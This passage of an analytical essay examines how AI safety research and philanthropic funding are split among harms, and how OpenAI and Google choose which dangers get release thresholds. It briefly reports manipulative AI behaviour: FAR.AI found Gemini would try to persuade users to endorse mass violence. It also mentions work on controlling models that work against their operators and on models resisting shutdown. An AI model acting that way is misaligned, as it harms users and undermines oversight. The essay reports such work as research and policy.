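Counting papers comes closer to measuring research effort. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, while their share stayed between about 5% and 7%.

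Ethics research grew alongside safety research. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, while the total number of papers roughly tripled. Safety may have displaced some ethics work at the machine learning and language processing conferences, where the ethics share of papers fell to 4.2% in 2025 while the safety share reached 6.4%. But a share can fall because something else grows faster, and we don't know how many ethics papers there would have been without the growth in safety.

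Most of the new safety research was not about specific catastrophes either. Interpretability (working out how models produce their answers), attacks that test models for weaknesses, and training models to behave as intended made up 72% of safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, AI deception or ways of containing AI systems that act against their operators. Much of the work on those topics may appear in company reports instead of at conferences. Even so, these counts make it hard to describe the growth of safety research as money moving from discrimination to bioweapons, because many of the methods could be used against both.

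Silva's evidence of neglect is stronger. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this result is partly due to the definitions, since papers on social bias in language models usually counted as ethics. The researchers therefore checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. But a field can neglect a harm without taking resources from people who work on it, and race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 a year to 69 over the same period.

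Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had worked in both.

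A divide like this could make crowding out less likely in the short run. If few fairness researchers would move to work on loss of control, hiring more people for that work would take few away from fairness. The two fields would then compete for people who have not yet specialised, such as students, and for money, which moves more easily than expertise. Roytburg and Miller present the distraction argument as one cause of the divide and do not judge whether it is correct.

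None of these studies settles the question, because they don't show what the same researchers and funders would have done if concern about catastrophe had not grown. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing the question empirically. One way would be to compare how many people universities hired to work on discrimination in the five years after narrowly winning or narrowly missing a large safety grant. Researchers could similarly examine a foundation's other grants after it opens a programme on catastrophic risk.

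### Whether AI safety should cover every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose to remove the boundary between the camps. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on bias and privacy would then belong to the field as much as work on loss of control. They care about the definition mainly because a field's boundaries influence who gets funding and whom governments consult.

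They compare three imagined research communities:

- In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much they should reduce harm of any kind.
- In the Catastrophic Scenario, it ranks them by how much they should reduce catastrophic harm from future systems.
- In the Engineering Scenario, it considers any harm but accepts only projects that use engineering methods.

In each case, governments consult experts on the same basis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the second and third communities would prevent less harm, because they would automatically pass over some good projects. The engineering community, for instance, would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent systems would seek power.

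They give further reasons against the catastrophic version. Researchers can test their methods more easily on systems that already exist. Different harms can also have the same cause: a language model may produce hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in its training data. And if only future catastrophes count, two teams could run nearly identical experiments and only the one that mentions future systems would be doing "safety". *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) also argues for a wider field, partly because damage to jobs and incomes might build up into a catastrophe.

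Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to a possible objection that widening the field would take effort away from catastrophic risks. They argue that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and that the community will still choose it if it reduces more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it won't reduce more harm, but their argument does not depend on this.

### Why a wide scope need not spread effort widely

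Their answer shows that a wide scope lets every domain compete for effort without guaranteeing any domain a share. In the 49-team example, if A is loss of control, B is biological misuse and C is fraud, a community in the Safe Scenario would give fraud four teams. If each domain took ten teams to enter, fraud would get none, even though it would still count as part of AI safety.

The argument also assumes that the community can tell which projects reduce the most harm. A group that ranks all projects correctly will do at least as well as one that ignores some of them. But if work on existing systems is easier to assess, a wide community might undervalue work on catastrophes. Suppose it believes work in A and B is half as effective as it really is. The table compares the harm it would avert with the harm averted by a community that works only on catastrophes.

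| Community | No entry cost | Entry cost of 10 teams each |
|---|---|---|
| All harms, correct estimates | 49.0 | 37.5 |
| All harms, undervalues work on catastrophes | 47.5 | 32.9 |
| Catastrophes only | 47.0 | 37.5 |

Without entry costs, the wide community does slightly better than the narrow one despite its mistake. With entry costs, the narrow community does better, because the mistake leads the wide one to set up work on fraud with 19 teams that would have averted more harm in A. A narrow scope looks harmless here because the example makes fraud work the least productive. If each unit of harm from fraud counted double, ignoring fraud would lose about 8 units out of 55 without entry costs. So Harding and Kirk-Giannini are probably right that nobody should exclude a domain by definition, but the gain from including every domain depends on how well the community can compare them.

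Defining AI safety broadly would also give the critics less than they might expect. Ranking projects purely by how much harm they reduce leaves no room for a duty specific to one domain. Speakers of a minority language whom a hiring tool treats unfairly could still get nothing, even though everyone agrees that fixing the tool is safety work. To be sure of protection, they would also need a guaranteed minimum of safety effort.

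This matters for how organisations arrange their staff. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Bristow and colleagues suggest that separate teams or departments can each handle different concerns, which would let an organisation act on several priorities without first agreeing on how to rank them. A merged team could share tools and move people to wherever they would prevent the most harm. But a manager who believes that loss of control matters most could also quickly move every discrimination specialist to work on it, which is harder when another department employs them.

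## How philanthropic funders have divided their money

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has separate AI and biosecurity teams, and one person leads its grantmaking in both fields. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures that show how it has divided its money between the two.

### AI and biosecurity at Coefficient Giving

The AI figures cover technical safety research, security and field-building (training people and supporting organisations so that more can work on AI safety).

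| Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI spending ÷ biosecurity spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected by December | Over $150 million by early September | Not comparable |

The 2026 figures aren't directly comparable because the AI figure is a projection for the whole year and the biosecurity figure covers about eight months. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 6.7, but if biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would reach about $217 million by December and the ratio would be 4.6. AI's share may therefore have risen or fallen. Plans also change quickly. In a call for proposals that closed in May, Coefficient Giving expected to give more than $100 million to biosecurity in all of 2026.

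Both budgets more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the ratio between them barely changed. If Coefficient Giving had reserved $30 million a year for biosecurity, the ratio would have risen to almost 12. But a steady ratio is consistent with at least two very different rules. In the 49-team example, the best split keeps the same proportions however many teams there are, so a funder trying to avert the most harm would double both budgets if its total doubled. A funder that gave each field a fixed percentage, perhaps because it splits money among worldviews, would do the same.

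Even if we knew that Coefficient Giving was trying to avert the most harm, we could not tell from the ratio alone how effective it thinks each field is. If returns follow square-root curves, as in the example, a ratio of 5.4 implies that a given sum averts about 2.3 times as much harm in AI as in biosecurity. If returns are logarithmic, the multiple is 5.4. Both figures leave out what governments and other donors already spend in each field.

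The ratio also depends on what counts as AI. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund updated on 1 November, lists $324 million in 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund. Adding a second fund, for catastrophic risks, brings the total to $409 million. The 2025 ratio would be 5.0 with the first total and 6.3 with the second.

The ratio also does not compare loss of control with biological misuse. The biosecurity team worries that AI could help people make weapons, but it also worries about dangers that could arise without AI, such as mirror bacteria (microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules). An AI safety grant, meanwhile, may pay for tests of biological misuse.

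### A few very large grants

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). That is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's whole AI budget for 2024. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to stay in control of models that may be working against their operators. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. If all three grants count towards 2026, they make up almost 30% of the $1 billion expected for the year.

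These sums are commitments that grantees may take years to spend, so they don't measure the research done in the month or year they were made. Epoch AI's grant comes to about $23 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving is growing quickly, partly because it thinks transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use those donors' money well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it values money given today above money given in two years. When it is confident in a team, it prefers to fund that team heavily from the start, which may also help a new organisation meet its entry costs.

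Some of the extra money may achieve less than its size suggests. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries and larger budgets for computing power. If a grantee pays its existing researchers 30% more, the raises lead to more research only if they keep someone who would have left or attract someone new. If a new recruit would otherwise have worked on fraud or discrimination, those fields lose a researcher.

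Whether $160 million is too much for one organisation depends on what the second $80 million achieves compared with the best proposals that Coefficient Giving turned down. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones. Outsiders would learn more about marginal returns from a list of the proposals it narrowly rejected than from the list of grants.

Coefficient Giving hedges against uncertainty about when transformative AI might arrive. In 2025 it launched a team to plan for its arrival within the next few years, while its other AI teams each cover a theme and consider a range of dates. This doesn't protect it against being wrong about which harm matters most, because all these teams could put most of their money into preventing loss of control.

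### When grantmakers run out of time

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, as it was when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work for a year or two, partly because the organisation struggled to hire people with technical skills. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. An older hiring post, *New roles on my team*, also describes technical AI safety giving as far below its proper long-run level. The budgets of that period are therefore not a reliable measure of how large the organisation thought the danger was.

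When a funder is short of staff, large grants can be the better choice even if small ones achieve more per dollar. Suppose that investigating any grant takes four weeks, and that a $20 million grant averts 10 units of harm while a $1 million grant averts 2. The small grant averts four times as much harm per dollar, but the large one averts five times as much per week of the grantmaker's time. A funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers should therefore choose the large grant. This could explain some of the concentration in Coefficient Giving's portfolio, even if the funder doesn't believe that a few organisations deserve most of the money.

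The same shortage can leave a kind of harm unfunded. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. If one of them spent the year building a $5 million programme against voice-cloning fraud, the programme would take about 2.3% of the teams' grantmaking time but only 0.5% of the expected budget. A board that considered only the dollar cost would underestimate how much other grantmaking the programme displaces.

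Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations so that each grantmaker can get more done. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first speaking with its leader, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster decisions let Coefficient Giving fund more projects, but probably also make it more likely to miss a flaw in one.

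It has also said that it is hiring aggressively, but its careers page had no open roles when Manifund checked in mid-October, only a form for general expressions of interest. It may just have been between hiring rounds.

Another solution is to let other people make the small grants. In September, Coefficient Giving handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, averaging about $7,200 each, so the money for Resolution would pay for more than 22,000 grants of that size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly funds work against existential risk from AI, gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. Delegation brings in people who know different projects, but the grants will address a wider range of harms only if some of those people work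 on other harms.

### Funders that draw the lines differently

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists "AI resilience" as one of three programmes on its website. According to Manifund, the programme's priorities are biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. The first three are kinds of threat or technical work, but the fourth is defined by who is affected, so it overlaps with the usual categories of danger. For example, a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm could fall under either model safety or young people.

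It makes sense for a funder that aims to be fair to name a group as a priority, but doing so does not guarantee the group any money. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Outsiders can't tell how much young people will get, or whether the foundation chose this priority because OpenAI's products might harm them.

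The OpenAI Foundation's published grants mostly serve purposes other than reducing AI harms. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore how AI can help their communities. In October, the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to improve city services through AI. These grants may do a lot of good, but they are mainly meant to spread AI's benefits, so they should not count as effort against AI harms.

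Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates its AI safety work on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. AI welfare ranked low for severity in the expert survey, so a funder that followed that ranking would probably not have funded it.

Longview Philanthropy moves most of its money by advising wealthy donors on which grants to make, so its totals reflect what those donors agreed to fund as well as what Longview thinks best. It has separate funds for advanced AI and nuclear weapons policy, so a donor who chooses one of them has partly decided how the money is divided before Longview picks any grants.

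SFF split its main 2026 round into three tracks and expected the Freedom Track to distribute $2 million to $4 million. According to Manifund, that track ended up with $31.2 million of the $63.1 million recommended. The Main Track received $13.5 million and the Fairness Track $8 million, and another $10.4 million was attributed to SFF's "Synthetic Mean Recommender". Twelve part-time recommenders took part, and two donors supplied the money. As with the moral parliaments, the split depended on the procedure as well as on the participants' values. The total was also more than double the top of SFF's estimate, so the Freedom Track did not simply grow at the others' expense. The Fairness Track's name alone does not show that it funded work on discrimination.

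Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, looked for gaps in institutions. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
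| Apart Research | $200,000 | Manipulation tests for the European Union's AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications to defend UK safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

About 60% of the money went to work on manipulation, and the reasoning resembled an argument about marginal returns. Founders Pledge says that Google was the only major developer whose safety framework formally tracked this danger. The AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers in August but lacked the capacity to run the tests, so a small sum could fill that gap before then.

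The best evidence for the largest grant comes from FAR.AI's earlier work, which found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when users made the same request directly. After FAR.AI reported this, Google cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That change came before the new grant, and nobody has measured how much harm it averted. FAR.AI might also have paid for the new tests without the grant, since *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes more than $30 million in commitments from other funders in 2025.

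Other funders choose projects by who can act on AI safety. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. A single project of this kind might reduce several harms, so a funder could not neatly divide its cost between loss of control and biological misuse.

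### How much depends on one funder

Manifund's bulletin covers 13 funders. The table shows the largest seven by expected giving in 2026, with the basis for each estimate.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate from partial announcements |
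| Longview | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give across its focus areas |
| Astralis | Not given | 100 | A target in a job advertisement |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected total for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 | Mostly estimates and extrapolations |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

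Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and would supply 54% of the 2026 total. So the field seems to be growing less dependent on it, even though Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its spending.

Much of this change rests on estimates. Coefficient Giving's share would be about 63% if the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million it was finalising in June and Longview only repeated its 2025 total. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Longview's figure for the year at about $354 million, compared with $200 million in November, by doubling a six-month increase in its running total. Coefficient Giving's figure is also uncertain. Its announcement applies the $1 billion to AI, but Manifund's profile describes the money as being for catastrophic risks in general. If $150 million of that is for biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's share of AI funding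 falls to about 50%.

The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot is also listed among the smaller funders. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the overall picture. Indeed, removing $50 million of double counting from the smaller funders' totals would raise Coefficient Giving's share by less than two percentage points.

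The table can also make donors look more independent than they are. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also supplying $29 million of SFF's main round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which several donors share evaluators. A research group with grants from all three may think it has three separate sources of support, even though much of the money in each comes from Moskovitz.

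FAR.AI says that diversified funding helps it stay independent, offer researchers long-term jobs and survive changes in what donors want. Dependence on a single dominant funder can also leave a gap across the whole field. If Coefficient Giving underestimates some danger, other donors have to notice and pay for the missing work. If it halved its AI spending, the field would lose $500 million, more than the OpenAI Foundation and Longview together are likely to give this year.

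Having more donors offers less protection if they all become poorer at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and SFF's other donor, the investor Jaan Tallinn, also depend heavily on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and links it to two companies going public. Anthropic had done so by late November. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher.

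Another person replied that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less after one. This makes sense for dangers from systems that a crash would delay or prevent. It makes less sense for fraud or discrimination, since criminals and employers could keep using the models they already have, and work on those harms could need as much money as before.

In October, Coefficient Giving acted to reduce one conflict of interest. When it or Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it will by default give the Against Malaria Foundation all its shares. This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's policy grants from affecting the value of its own investments. It does not make the donors' existing wealth less dependent on AI.

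### Harms with no funder on the list

None of the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin is dedicated to discrimination, labour, privacy or fraud. The OpenAI Foundation comes closest on labour, because it is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects. A German investor launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September with €50 million over three to seven years. Its concerns include AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that a fund associated with that industry body awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects. The fund's calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content, which could include cloned voices.

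Manifund's bulletin may leave out grants for work on the missing harms, because Manifund wrote it for people who want to raise money, donate or find work in AI safety. A foundation that pays lawyers to challenge a biased hiring tool may call this civil rights work, and a trade union may pay for research on automation from its members' dues. Manifund's larger database, Trace, covers more than 800 funders and $3.5 billion, but it too tracks AI safety funding, so it could miss the same grants.

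Some funders do exclude these harms deliberately. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, although it invites founders to take on critical problems "that no one owns" and its funding can exceed $200 million for the largest projects. A new group working on scams would be ineligible even if no one else was working on that problem. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* is narrower still. It limits one grantmaker's giving to work that might delay or prevent a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, on the grounds that such a system would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe.

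A specialist can reasonably leave a harm to others, as long as others are working on it. This condition matters more when a funder supplies over half the money on the list. The bulletin isn't enough to tell whether others are working on AI fraud, since banks and consumer regulators probably pay for much of that work, and their accounts may not separate AI scams from other scams.

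## How developers and governments choose the harms they work on

A funder who leaves AI fraud to banks, or weapons tests to AI companies, is relying on those organisations to do the work. Developers and governments publish lists of the dangers they cover, usually with reasons, and those reasons affect which harms others should work on. Somebody else may need to work on a harm that a company leaves out because it lacks the skills to reduce it, but perhaps not on one it leaves out because the danger is small.

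### What Google DeepMind takes on and what it defers

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out structural risks because a developer is badly placed to address them and each one often needs its own remedy. They also leave out mistakes, such as when an AI system that runs a power grid overloads a line because it lacks information about needed maintenance. They expect less harm from mistakes because ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and they expect these practices to work about as well on AI errors. They concede that severe harm from human error is rare partly because they set a high bar for what counts as severe.

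Shah and colleagues argue that research on severe harms has to start before there is clear evidence that AI has the dangerous capability, because such harms are too serious to let happen before deciding how to respond. They limit their plan to severe harms partly for this reason, although they say that others matter too. By the same reasoning, a developer could let less severe harms such as voice-cloning scams appear, study them and then design a defence. That may be an efficient way to learn, but it leaves the first victims unprotected.

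They defer any danger whose underlying capabilities they can't yet foresee, such as goal drift, in which a system's aims change over time, or new risks from superintelligence. They consider these dangers possible, since they see no fundamental barrier to AI that surpasses people. They defer them because they assume that capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, researchers can prepare for the next few steps and expect to notice later dangers before they arrive.

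Growth that is smooth relative to effort can still be very fast in calendar time. Suppose a danger is three steps of progress away and preparing for it takes two years. If each step takes a year, researchers can safely wait a year before starting. If AI begins to automate AI research and each step takes three months, the danger arrives in nine months and they should have started 15 months ago. Shah and colleagues consider such an acceleration plausible, so they favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods, and suggest that AI could do more of the safety work. This is a reasonable answer if AI speeds up safety research about as much as it speeds up everything else.

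Superintelligence might be the largest risk, but a researcher who can't say what such a system would be like may have little useful work to do on it today. Deferring the work for this reason is closer to a judgement about marginal returns than about the size of the danger.

### Which dangers have thresholds

Several developers have made their choice of harms part of company policy. They test new models for specific dangerous capabilities, and a model that reaches a set threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, or sometimes before development continues. The choice of capabilities to test matters because reaching a threshold can delay a product.

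OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document has a different list. The list in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, differs from both.

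| Domain | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI's legal framework | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Threshold, plus a lower warning level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Covered, no tiers of their own | Covered by the same thresholds as biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Two thresholds |
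| AI that evades human control | Research only | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Lower warning level |
| Manipulation | Left out | Covered, no tiers | Exploratory threshold |

None of the three has a domain for discrimination, lost privacy, unemployment or ordinary fraud. A harm's absence from the table means that no test result for it triggers these rules. The companies may still work on that harm, since both say they deal with less severe harms through other policies.

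OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

Anthropic chose a narrower set of harms in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares policies from twelve developers, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In that version, Anthropic had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that automates AI research, and kept cyberattacks under review without a threshold. Anthropic has since replaced that version.

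### How OpenAI and Google justify their lists

Google gives expected harm as its reason. It says that early research suggests these are the domains where significant or severe risks are most likely to arise. OpenAI is more explicit. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
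- the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could repair it.

These criteria do not rank dangers by expected harm. Suppose AI fraud is certain to cost people $50 billion next year, while an AI cyberattack has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss from fraud is five times as large, but only the cyberattack meets OpenAI's severity threshold. The threshold is defensible as a way to decide which dangers should be able to stop a release, because a company can still fix its fraud controls afterwards, but it would be a poor way to decide how many people should work on fraud.

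OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) similarly describe Google's framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Both statements resemble the common rule of allocating effort in proportion to expected harm, which overlooks how much the extra effort would achieve.

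Requiring that a capability be measurable partly makes up for this, since an evaluator can do little about a danger that nobody knows how to test for. But the requirement can also exclude a grave danger, as happened with nuclear weapons. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to a research list. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the danger alone, and that a weapon also requires material and equipment that are hard to get. The decision therefore rested mostly on expertise and legal access. OpenAI says it will consult the US government and give priority to research on nuclear risks, which it expects to be substantially more severe than radiological ones.

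OpenAI also uses the research list for dangers that are not yet measurable, promising to work out how the harm could occur and to develop tests. This is part of the initial work that the 49-team example describes, done for domains that OpenAI might track later. The framework contains no figure for how much OpenAI is putting into this work, although the amount matters a great deal.

Within the category of biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI says it will concentrate on testing biological capabilities because they could do more damage, though it will build safeguards against both. It uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category, which saves evaluation time but risks missing a model that is unusually good at chemistry.

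In April 2026, Google added lower warning levels for harm that would be "significant" but not severe. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction and AI that might evade human control, and Google says it may add more. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no lower level, so a model that helped criminals commit many modest frauds could still stay below every threshold.

Both companies also consider other developers' models. Google says that releasing a capable model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model without them, provided that it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. This reasoning is sound for the extra harm from one release, but if every developer follows it, safeguards could weaken everywhere,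 which is presumably why OpenAI added its conditions. Google also notes that some protections work only if the whole industry adopts them, so how much one company's effort achieves depends partly on what its competitors do.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the best domain in which to compare reasons, because within five months OpenAI dropped it and Google added it.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI says that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria, which it links to its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. The first reason is about the scale of the harm, and the second is about who can act, much like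 Shah and colleagues' reason for leaving out structural risks.

The harm from persuasive AI is not obviously too small to meet OpenAI's criteria. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual, and they counted losses of $100 billion as catastrophic. False information and persuasive AI overlap only partly, and the panel may well be too pessimistic. But the panel's judgement differs enough from OpenAI's that OpenAI should explain which of its criteria persuasion fails, and why.

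OpenAI still addresses persuasion in other ways. It prohibits people from using its products for political campaigning, investigates influence operations and supports laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It also relies on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Under the new version, models should help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect it. These measures might reduce manipulation more than a threshold would, but the Preparedness Framework has no persuasion test that could hold back a very persuasive model.

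By contrast, Google added a risk category for persuasive models in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) says the category covers models that could become persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. A model meets the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Flynn and colleagues say the addition builds on Google's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google gives expected harm as one reason for the threshold, but its existing expertise seems to have made the threshold possible. This is sensible, because a company with a working test has already done the initial work. But two companies facing the same danger could make different choices because only one had done the research.

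Google calls its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory and expects that it may change a lot. It recommends the same level of security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. For AI that could fully automate AI research, another domain on its list, it recommends security two levels higher, even if this greatly slows innovation.

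Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left out persuasion because Anthropic, though it recognised the danger, thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. In effect, Anthropic chose to wait until it knew more, while Google set a provisional threshold and planned to improve it.

OpenAI returned to the subject of manipulation in May 2026 because of the law. The Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference and other campaigns to distort public opinion, but OpenAI has not defined risk levels for it. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring how people use a model after release will often work better than testing the model beforehand.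 This seems right for influence operations, which involve many accounts and messages that laboratory tests would not reveal, but it is less convincing for a model that manipulates one person at a time in private conversations.

OpenAI's new document doesn't contradict Founders Pledge's claim that Google was the only major developer formally tracking manipulation, if tracking a danger requires setting a threshold for it.

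### What European law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. METR's (2025) sample policy for developers and OpenAI's legal framework cover the same four. The code also asks developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination could qualify, but developers have much more freedom to decide that it doesn't.

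Developers now have reason to work on manipulation partly because the law requires it, however they rank that harm themselves. A legal mandate can also lower the threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's own framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its legal framework includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion.

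Most fraud is still not covered, because the $1 billion in losses has to come from a single incident. If scammers use a cloned voice to take $2,000 from each of a million people, they steal $2 billion, but probably in a million separate incidents. A rule that added up losses over a year could cover these scams. Lawmakers may have good reasons to regulate scams through banks and consumer agencies instead, but victims lose just as much in total when the losses are spread over many incidents.

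The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcing the mandate. Founders Pledge, a private donor, thought the office could not run manipulation tests without outside help, and paid for some of that help. If the office can test for cyberattacks but not for manipulation, developers have more reason to take cyberattacks seriously, even though the code lists both.

METR's sample policy has headings for adequate evaluation resources and for allocating resources to the people responsible for managing risks. An enforcer could use such commitments to ask how many people test for each risk. Otherwise, a company could address every risk on the list while assigning a large team to one and a part-time employee to another.

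### What Britain left out

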